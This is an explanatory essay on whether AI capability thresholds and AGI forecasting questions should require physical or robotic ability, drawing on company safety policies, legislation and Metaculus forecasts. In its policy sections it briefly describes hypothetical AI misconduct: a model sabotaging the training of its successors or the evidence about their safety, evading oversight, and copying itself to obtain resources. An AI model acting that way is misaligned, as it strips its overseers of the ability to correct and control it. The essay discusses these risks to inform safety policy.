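# Should AI risk thresholds require physical ability?

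## What a risk threshold is and how physical ability can enter it

Companies that build advanced AI publish capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. Forecasters write similar definitions when they ask when AI will reach a given level. Both groups have to decide whether physical ability counts. Suppose an AI system could do every job that a person can do from home with a laptop, from accountancy to software engineering, but could not wire a house. Some definitions would place that system past the threshold, while others would not, because it controls no robot that can do an electrician's work.

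An analyst at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, calculated that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative scenario and grow it more than tenfold in an optimistic scenario, which the analyst thought more likely. Yet a system that could do this work would still depend on people for the power lines and chip factories that keep it running. The dispute over physical requirements (the parts of a definition that require competence in the physical world) is largely about how much protection that dependence gives.

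### Thresholds and operational definitions

People use "risk threshold" loosely, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses it only for a limit on risk itself, meaning how likely and how severe a harm may be before an organisation finds it unacceptable. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An AI company might likewise require that its model not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given cost by more than a set number of percentage points.

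Nobody can yet estimate such numbers reliably for AI, so Koessler and colleagues recommend an indirect route. A company first decides how much risk it will accept. It then traces the pathways from model to harm, works out at which abilities the risk would pass the limit, and makes those abilities its capability threshold. In daily practice it tests models for the abilities. (Laws also use thresholds of training computation, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU's AI Act. These are easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use them only to pick out models for a closer look.)

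METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve company policies, nine of which include capability thresholds. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Of these policies, Google DeepMind's method is the most relevant to robots. The company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of abilities the model would need to cause it. By that logic, a threshold should include robot skill only when the harm cannot happen without it. Robot skill would not be included if a model could do the damage using only a computer, or could get people to do the physical work.

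A threshold also needs an operational definition, one made up of tests or observations, so that people can agree whether an AI system has met it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the standard that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly human breadth of ability, meets that standard poorly. Four researchers argued in a *Nature* commentary, summarised in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that generally intelligent systems already exist. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, concluded that the models of early 2026 were not AGI, because they were still worse than almost everyone at some cognitive tasks, such as managing a project that takes more than a couple of days. The two sides apply different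 tests, so more facts about the models would not settle their disagreement.

### A trigger for safeguards and a target for forecasts

A threshold defined to trigger safeguards must do so before the harm occurs. Koessler and colleagues place the trigger at the point where a company decides whether a high-stakes step, such as releasing a model, may go ahead without further safety measures. Safeguards take time to build, so a good trigger is set some way below the dangerous level. If harm becomes possible in month 20 and the safeguards take eight months to install, the trigger has to fire by month 12. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a little of this foresight, since developers must define at least one risk tier that their model has not yet reached. A false alarm wastes money and time, but a late trigger may do far more damage, so the people who write triggers have a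 reason to set them early.

A forecasting target needs wording clear enough that people who didn't write it can decide years later whether it was met. It also has to track something people care about, or an accurate forecast is of little use. It doesn't have to be met early. Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus include a robot task.

Physical requirements affect these two uses differently. If AI matches people at computer-based work in year C and at physical work in year P, a definition that requires both is met only in the later of the two years, max(C, P). Adding a physical requirement can therefore only delay the date or leave it unchanged. A delay does not harm a forecast as long as readers know what the question measures. But a company would operate without the stronger safeguards between C and P, which is acceptable only if the harm cannot occur in that time.

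### Five grades of physical requirement

Definitions differ in how much physical ability they require, and it helps to have names for the steps.

| Physical requirement | Example of what would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| None | A model handles a company's accounts, contracts and programming. |
| Control of existing machines through a computer | A model operates the instruments of an automated laboratory over a network. |
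| One demonstrated robot task | A robot enters a stranger's home and makes a pot of coffee. |
| Parity with people in most physical jobs | Robots wire houses, repair cars and lay bricks as well as people do. |
| A self-sustaining industry | AI-run mines, power plants and factories maintain and copy themselves without human help. |

A cognitive-only definition has no physical requirement and counts only work that AI can do through a computer. Including control of existing machines adds a small physical element. OpenAI's most severe biological threshold, as METR quotes it, includes a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat with no human intervention. The model doesn't need its own robot body because laboratories already contain the machines.

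Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, the best-known single robot task. It is easy to see whether a robot has made the coffee, but less clear what success would prove. Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues (2023) raise this problem in *Levels of AGI* about a similar set of five tasks from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. They note that failing some of the tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but passing them may not show that it is one. A machine could work well in kitchens and still perform very badly in a crawl space.

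Todd lists the two most demanding grades as separate milestones because they would have different effects. AI that does most economically important tasks more efficiently than people, including robotic manipulation (handling objects with a robot hand or gripper), would make human workers economically obsolete. AI that automates its own factors of production, such as chips and solar panels, could set off an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows rapidly once robots and automated factories build more of themselves. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, goes further because it requires AI systems and machines that could carry on indefinitely with no humans alive.

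The grades are not strictly ordered. An industry designed around robots might sustain itself without any machine that could rewire an old house or cut hair. Robots might also match people at most physical jobs in tests even if there were far too few of them to run a single mine.

A self-sustaining industry therefore depends on deployment as well as ability, because somebody has to have built the mines, the factories and enough robots to staff them. Morris and colleagues advise against including deployment in a definition of AGI, because law, custom and safety concerns can hold back a system that is technically able to do the work. That objection seems right for a trigger. A trigger that included deployment would also depend on the world's stock of robots, which a company can't measure by testing its model before release. An unchanged model could cross the threshold because another firm had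 opened a factory. A company could rewrite the threshold as a hypothetical (the model could run such an industry if one existed), but it is hard to see how an evaluator would check that. The objection has less force for a forecast, because when AI could outlast humanity depends partly on when the factories are built.

### How definitions of AGI left the physical world

Early descriptions of human-level AI assumed it could do physical work. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts that in 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would grease a car and have a fight, as well as read Shakespeare and play office politics.

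The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in 1997, in Mark Gubrud's paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. He mentioned industry because he was writing about war between well-matched powers. He argued that a military production system fully automated by AI would make such a confrontation unstable, since each side would feel pressure to start a build-up first. His definition could require machines that do the physical work, or only an AI that does the thinking people now do.

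According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently coined the same phrase in 2001. Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised a narrower description than Gubrud's: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't exclude physical work, so a cognitive-only system could satisfy it as written only if physical work makes up less than half of economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI did not have robots in mind, given that the company closed its robotics division in 2021. Whether physical work counts matters because the charter also uses the definition as a trigger. OpenAI commits to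 stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI and to start helping it, typically when the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Counting physical work would delay that point by however long it takes to develop capable robots.

Google DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI explicitly exclude physical ability. Morris and colleagues rank general systems by how they compare with people on a "wide range of non-physical tasks". An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. They left out physical ability partly because most existing definitions already concerned cognitive tasks and physical abilities seemed to be lagging. They allowed that an AI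 might need a body to learn certain things about the world, but the body would then be a means of reaching AGI, not part of its definition. In their view, physical skill makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They also expected many of the concerns about existential risk to emerge at the virtuoso and superhuman levels, which a system could reach without any physical ability.

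Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives a less flattering account of the change. She told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. In Science Friday's *‘Artificial General Intelligence’ Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she called the word "cognitive" a caveat that companies use to exclude work ChatGPT is not going to do, such as fixing plumbing or reroofing a house. If Mitchell is right, the definitions dropped physical ability because it was hard to achieve, without anyone first showing that it was irrelevant to danger.

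This difficulty is known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, perhaps impossible, to make them perceive and move as well as a one-year-old child. Moravec argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve their skill at seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because people are still bad at it.

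Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that age alone cannot make a skill hard to copy, because basic communication is old and computers are far better at it than people. The skill must also have mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction, so that selection kept improving it. Perception and muscle control meet both conditions. Erdil's rough test for such skills is that people differ little in them, which is why they look easy. On this basis he expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons later. The first part of that forecast has held up well. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has recently produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program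 into another language in under two weeks.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems plausible only because of which problems researchers find interesting. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers (tic-tac-toe) or hard for both (predicting stock prices), but these get little attention, and the remaining tasks make it look as if whatever is easy for people is hard for computers, and vice versa. This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but a much weaker one to Mitchell's history, which depends only on robot hands having lagged. The essay's other objection matters more for thresholds. Computer vision was a standard example of a skill that would be hard for machines, until object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013. Robotics could do the same, so a definition that assumes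 robots will stay clumsy depends on something the paradox cannot guarantee.

More recent definitions mostly cover only work that can be done on a computer. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing on the term, uses it to mean AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even when a project lasts for months. It treats general-purpose robots as something such AI might later bring about. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs at the median human level on most "cognitive" tasks. They leave forecasts of robotics out of scope, but acknowledge that the form and scale of AI's interfaces with the world will matter greatly.

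Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, include some physical ability. They divide cognition into ten faculties and propose comparing AI systems with a sample of adults on each one. One faculty, generation, includes control of "a body or robotic actuators" along with writing, speech and operating a computer. They leave open how evaluators should combine the scores within a faculty. If evaluators used a simple average, a system with no body could still beat the median person on generation, and therefore on all ten faculties.

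## What company safety policies ask of a model

The companies that build the most capable models write their safety policies around particular harms, with a capability threshold for each. Almost none of these thresholds require the model to have physical abilities. Where a harm involves physical work, such as making a biological weapon, the companies generally assume that people will do it. The policies mention robots mainly as something that AI might help to invent.

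### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and sabotage

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the voluntary safety policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and then deploy it. The model needs no physical ability, because the person it helps would buy the ingredients, run the equipment and carry the product to the place of release. This is close to AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work on instructions from an AI system, except that here the person chose the goal. The threshold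 rests on the assumption that advice is a large part of what such people lack, which laboratory trials can test. Anthropic's safeguards at this level are consistent with this focus on advice, since they are mostly filters that block dangerous conversations and security measures against theft of the model.

For novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, Anthropic imagines a stronger team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. The model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to get from design to dissemination, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the threshold's wording, "end-to-end" describes what the team accomplishes. The model replaces the specialist, while the team does the bench work. But part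 of what a leading specialist brings to a laboratory may be manual skill, which a model without a body could replace only by teaching the team.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it once it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the problem to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Both kinds of tampering happen in software. The later catastrophe could well involve physical force, but Anthropic would act on the sabotage, possibly years earlier.

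This threshold depends partly on deployment, since a model with no access has little to sabotage. But Anthropic can know what access it has given Claude, while it could not measure the world's stock of robots.

### Robotics research without robots

The remaining threshold, for automated research and development, is the only one that mentions robotics. It covers AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI.

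Even the robotics example doesn't quite require physical ability, because Anthropic's wording accepts dramatic acceleration as an alternative to full automation. Replacing a whole robotics team would be harder, since roboticists build and repair hardware, but a model could greatly speed up the team by writing control software, designing parts and running simulations while people handled the machines. A system that works only through a computer could therefore qualify in any field on the list.

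For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, for three reasons. AI research probably suits current systems better than research in other fields does, and ability in it is easier to assess. Those two reasons would no longer apply if models became good at robotics research and somebody devised a decent test for it. The third reason is that automated AI research alone could speed up AI so much that the threats from all the other fields would also develop very quickly.

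Most of the case for leaving robotics out of the evaluation depends on that last claim. If it is right, a company that waited for evidence from robotics would lose time it needed. If robotics instead stays slow for reasons that better AI can't fix, the AI research threshold would make the company take on the burden of stronger safeguards sooner than robot-related threats required, although AI research could still be dangerous for other reasons.

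Anthropic has reasoned this way since October 2024, when it added an AI research threshold partly as an early warning for automated research in other domains. In the same revision, it downgraded an older threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to obtain resources and copy itself without help. Anthropic no longer thought the levels it had first considered called for stronger safeguards, so it made that ability a checkpoint that prompts further testing. The older threshold is the closest the policy has come to Cotra's self-sufficient AI population, but a model could have met it by copying itself onto computers that people kept running.

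### Replacing the research staff, or doubling the pace

Anthropic will consider the automated research threshold met if either of two tests is passed. Models pass the staff-replacement test if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did the same work for $5 billion would pass. The generous margin makes sense for a safety trigger because a company might pay extra for researchers that work faster or can be copied.

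The test covers research scientists and engineers at an AI company, who do nearly all their work through a computer, so passing it requires little physical ability. It leaves out the technicians who replace failed parts in data centres and everyone who makes the chips, so AI could pass it and still depend entirely on those people.

Under the acceleration test, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and with the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration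 if it continues.

"Double the rate" is easy to misread, so Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year the company triples its training computation and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computation, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold effective scale-up. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so it requires an 81-fold scale-up in a year rather than an 18-fold one.

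Physical limits also matter in this example. Suppose computation can still only triple each year, because chip factories and data centres take a long time to build. Algorithms would then have to become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient in a year instead of three times, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. A company that achieved an 81-fold gain simply by buying more chips would not meet the threshold, because automation would not be the cause.

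Anthropic has rewritten this test more than once. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic explained in April that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. That would be a weaker condition, because researchers who get twice as much done may not produce twice the progress, for instance if they use up the easy ideas or have to wait for computing power.

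In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it only offset a slowdown from other causes. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI assistance restores it. AI is then doubling the pace compared with a world without it, yet the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic excluded this case because the slowdown might go on cancelling the help from AI. A physical bottleneck can therefore delay the trigger even though the model needs no physical skill. Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that in turn speeds up the work, and it concedes that this has been hard to turn into a test.

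### The threshold Anthropic declared met in November 2026

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors, in an amended prospectus for its share offering, that it had met the threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this conclusion on its overall pace of progress and the abilities it expected future models to have, not on the performance of its existing models. In its prospectus eight days earlier, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

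The declaration rests on where Anthropic's research is heading, which the acceleration test allows for with the words "observe or expect". The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, does not contradict the declaration, because it assesses only one model. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain, and that the model did not seem close to replacing all the research staff.

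A trigger based on expected acceleration can apply sooner than one based on measured acceleration, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind the new models is finished. Zinner notes that Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because the company has not said which future models it has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when.

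Outsiders got a partial view five days before the declaration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, training computation and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

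The estimate of two is very uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as roughly 1.3 to 3, measured against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Much of that range is below the doubling that the policy requires. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, and even that evidence often had several plausible interpretations.

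Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold earlier is also in dispute. In its August risk report, the company put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

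In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged on 6 November that the research threshold had already been crossed. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.) Someone can consistently accept that judgment and hold that Cotra's own milestone, a self-sufficient AI population, has not yet been reached, because only the milestone has a physical requirement.

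The published case for the declaration did not rely on any robot test. If Anthropic had also required evidence from robotics, faster AI research would not have been enough to meet the threshold, and the measures tied to it would have been delayed. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports with outside review. These measures protect against stolen models, malicious insiders and AI systems with dangerous goals, which are no less urgent if robots are clumsy.

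Reaching a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the company's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. One exception is its promise to delay development, if necessary, when it has or will soon have a model past the automated research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close.

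### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets a High and a Critical level in each of three categories. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | Who does the physical work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Help a novice create a known threat | People |
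| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the engineering or synthesis itself through connected equipment | People, or laboratory machines |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, both levels | Find and exploit weaknesses or run attacks, against harder targets at the Critical level | None needed |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, both levels | Act as a strong research assistant (High) or fully automate AI research (Critical) | None needed |
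| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to add severe harm | People |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | None needed |
| Google DeepMind, harmful manipulation | Substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | None needed |
| Google DeepMind, machine-learning research | Substantially accelerate AI progress, or automate the work of any AI research team at Google | None needed |
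| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough to threaten human control | None needed |

OpenAI's Critical biological level comes closest to a physical requirement, but its criteria are joined by "or", so a model reaches the level by meeting either one. If a model could help an expert design a new pathogen in 2027 but could not run an automated laboratory until 2030, it would reach the level in 2027. If the laboratory skill came first, that alone would be enough. Including physical ability as an alternative can make a model reach the level sooner but never later, so it is much easier to defend than requiring it.

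OpenAI and Anthropic use similar measures for AI research but set different thresholds. AI would reach OpenAI's Critical level if it produced a generational improvement in models in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, where the normal rate is 9-fold a year, five times that pace would produce an effective scale-up of 9^5, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a year. That is so far beyond 81-fold that the supply of chips could matter much more, unless algorithms improved almost without limit. OpenAI also counts a superhuman research agent as Critical, however much hardware it has.

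Google DeepMind's automation level requires the model's costs to be roughly comparable to the human team's, which is stricter than Anthropic's factor of five. A model that did the whole job at four times the human team's cost would meet Anthropic's staff-replacement test but not Google DeepMind's.

Google DeepMind builds models that control robots, called Gemini Robotics, but none of its critical capability levels concerns skill with a robot. That fits the company's minimal-set method, since people can handle the materials for a weapon, and cyberattacks and manipulation require no physical ability.

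### Physical harm in the law

Company policies have influenced legislation. GovAI describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk in physical terms. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. But the model's part in the incident need not be physical. The model might give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user.

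Even the clause on murder and assault doesn't require a body. A robot could commit an assault, but a model could also kill by tampering with a hospital's drug pumps over a network. SB 53 doesn't set a level of ability either. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their own capability thresholds, so the companies decide whether those thresholds require physical ability.

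Anthropic's research threshold does not easily fit a definition based on single incidents, because a doubled pace of AI progress injures nobody by itself. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" more broadly, to cover risks such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. As with the risks California covers, a model can contribute to any of these through a computer or through other people.

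Elsewhere, the code lists the ability to control physical systems among the model capabilities that may be sources of risk, along with others such as deception, long-term planning and the automation of AI research. Developers who analyse a risk are to consider whether such capabilities contribute to it. Physical control can therefore add to a model's risk under the code, but a developer can't dismiss a risk merely because its model doesn't control a robot.

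## What forecasting questions ask, and how a robot test moves the date

Company policies almost never require physical ability. Forecasters are less consistent. Of the two best-known AGI questions on Metaculus, only one requires a robot, which must build a model car, and its forecast date is about three years later. The questions also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the robot test alone.

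### The two Metaculus questions

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), covers tasks that a typical college-educated person would find easy. The harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020), covers tasks that at least some people can do. Both require a single system to meet all four criteria.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
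|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming tasks, at the first attempt |
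| Remaining skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Silver Prize was offered for a program that could pass such a test in text, and nobody ever won it. In the adversarial version, the judges ask difficult questions chosen to expose the machine. Winograd schemas test common sense through ambiguous pronouns. For example, the machine has to work out that "it" is the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big".

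The weak question has no physical requirement. The general question requires an AI system that can autonomously assemble the car, given suitable robot hardware and human-readable instructions. The criteria reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* require only a single demonstration, so the robot may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth. The assembly criterion sets no time limit.

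Metaculus accepts a demonstration, a credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts, so a public test might not be necessary.

### The gap in the forecasts

In the most recent Metaculus figures, from 26 October 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the weak question and 1,900 the general one. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper one.

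| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 | 1 year 6 months |
| Median | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3 years 2 months |
| Upper quartile | 1 November 2029 | October 2036 | About 6 years 11 months |

The lower-quartile date for weakly general AI had already passed, even though Metaculus had not resolved the question. Some forecasters may believe that an existing system qualifies and that Metaculus will eventually backdate the answer, but many probably hadn't updated their forecasts.

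The figures also predate METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November by moving their forecasts earlier. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. That milestone has no physical requirement, so the news would probably bring the weak date closer more directly than the general one.

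The gap between the median dates can differ from the median wait between the two events. Suppose three futures are equally likely. Weakly general AI arrives in 2027 and general AI in 2036 in the first, 2028 and 2029 in the second, and 2030 and 2031 in the third. The median dates are 2028 and 2031, three years apart. But the wait is nine years in the first future and one year in each of the others, so the median wait is one year. The published quartiles are not enough to distinguish this situation from one in which every forecaster expects a steady three-year lag.

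The gap between the two dates has also changed over time. On 30 October 2025, the median for Anthony's question, on weakly general AI, was 17 October 2027, while the median for general AI was June 2033, more than five and a half years later. Over the following year, the weak date became six weeks earlier and the general date about two years and seven months earlier. Forecasts have swung widely in both directions, so this doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters became more optimistic about robots. The general date was April 2030 in February 2025, so it moved about three years later before moving earlier again. The weak date was as late as June 2028 in the middle of 2026, whereas The Decoder reported in 2023 that forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026.

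### Why the robot test does not explain the whole gap

The weak question may have only one unmet criterion, which is playing the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that, by the count of Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, earlier GPT models had met the other three by February 2026. On that count, the Turing test was met before the video game, although *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) considered it the hardest of the four because it is the only one with an opponent.

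Current models can probably pass the game test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites an independent test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra explored unfamiliar game-like environments and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. If current models can pass the game test, the weak date depends largely on when somebody runs it under the stated conditions and announces the result. The weak date would then be later than the arrival of the ability it is meant to track, and the gap would understate the difference between the two levels of ability.

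The general question has harder conditions even without the car. Exam questions and interview-level programming are unlikely to stop a model like GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The two-hour Turing test with hostile judges is more likely to, because a chatbot can give itself away by being too quick, too knowledgeable or too patient, and companies have little commercial reason to train models to hide such signs. If the Turing test is the last criterion that AI meets, the robot test adds no delay.

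The requirement for a single system could also add some delay. One company might have the best conversational model and another the best robot hand, and neither would qualify until somebody combined the two.

Forecasters choose which Metaculus questions to answer, so the two questions also draw groups that only partly overlap. Some people may respond to the words "general AI" in the title without thinking much about the kit. Answers from different groups may not be consistent. A third Metaculus question, with only 357 forecasters, asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI. The median answer is 28.1 months. Added to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the forecast date for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't strictly add up, but this mismatch is still a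 reason not to treat the three-year gap as a precise measurement.

*When will the first general AI system be devised*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, uses the same criteria as the general question but has shown an expected date in 2036. This differs from the Metaculus date partly because Manifold gives a mean, which a few very late dates can pull upwards, while Metaculus gives a median. The rest of the difference comes from Manifold's different and much smaller crowd, and perhaps from the two sites recording their forecasts at different times.

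*AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, shows a larger discrepancy. In April and May 2026, LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. That is almost twenty years later than the Metaculus date for a system that must also handle a robot, so the required level of skill and the choice of forecasters can affect the forecast date far more than whether the definition mentions robots.

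### Asking about the robot test alone

Metaculus could isolate the effect of the robot test by publishing two versions of the general question on the same day, identical except that one leaves out the car assembly. The short version would resolve when a single system meets the other three criteria, and the full version when it can also assemble the car. The robot test delays the date only if the system meets the other three criteria before it can assemble the car, and the delay is the time between the two. If a forecaster expects the other three criteria to be met in 2030 and the robot to be ready in 2029, the delay is zero. If they expect the robot in 2033, the delay is three years.

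The same people should answer both versions, with half starting on each, because their first answer may influence their second. They should also forecast the delay itself, since the difference between two medians can mislead, as described above.

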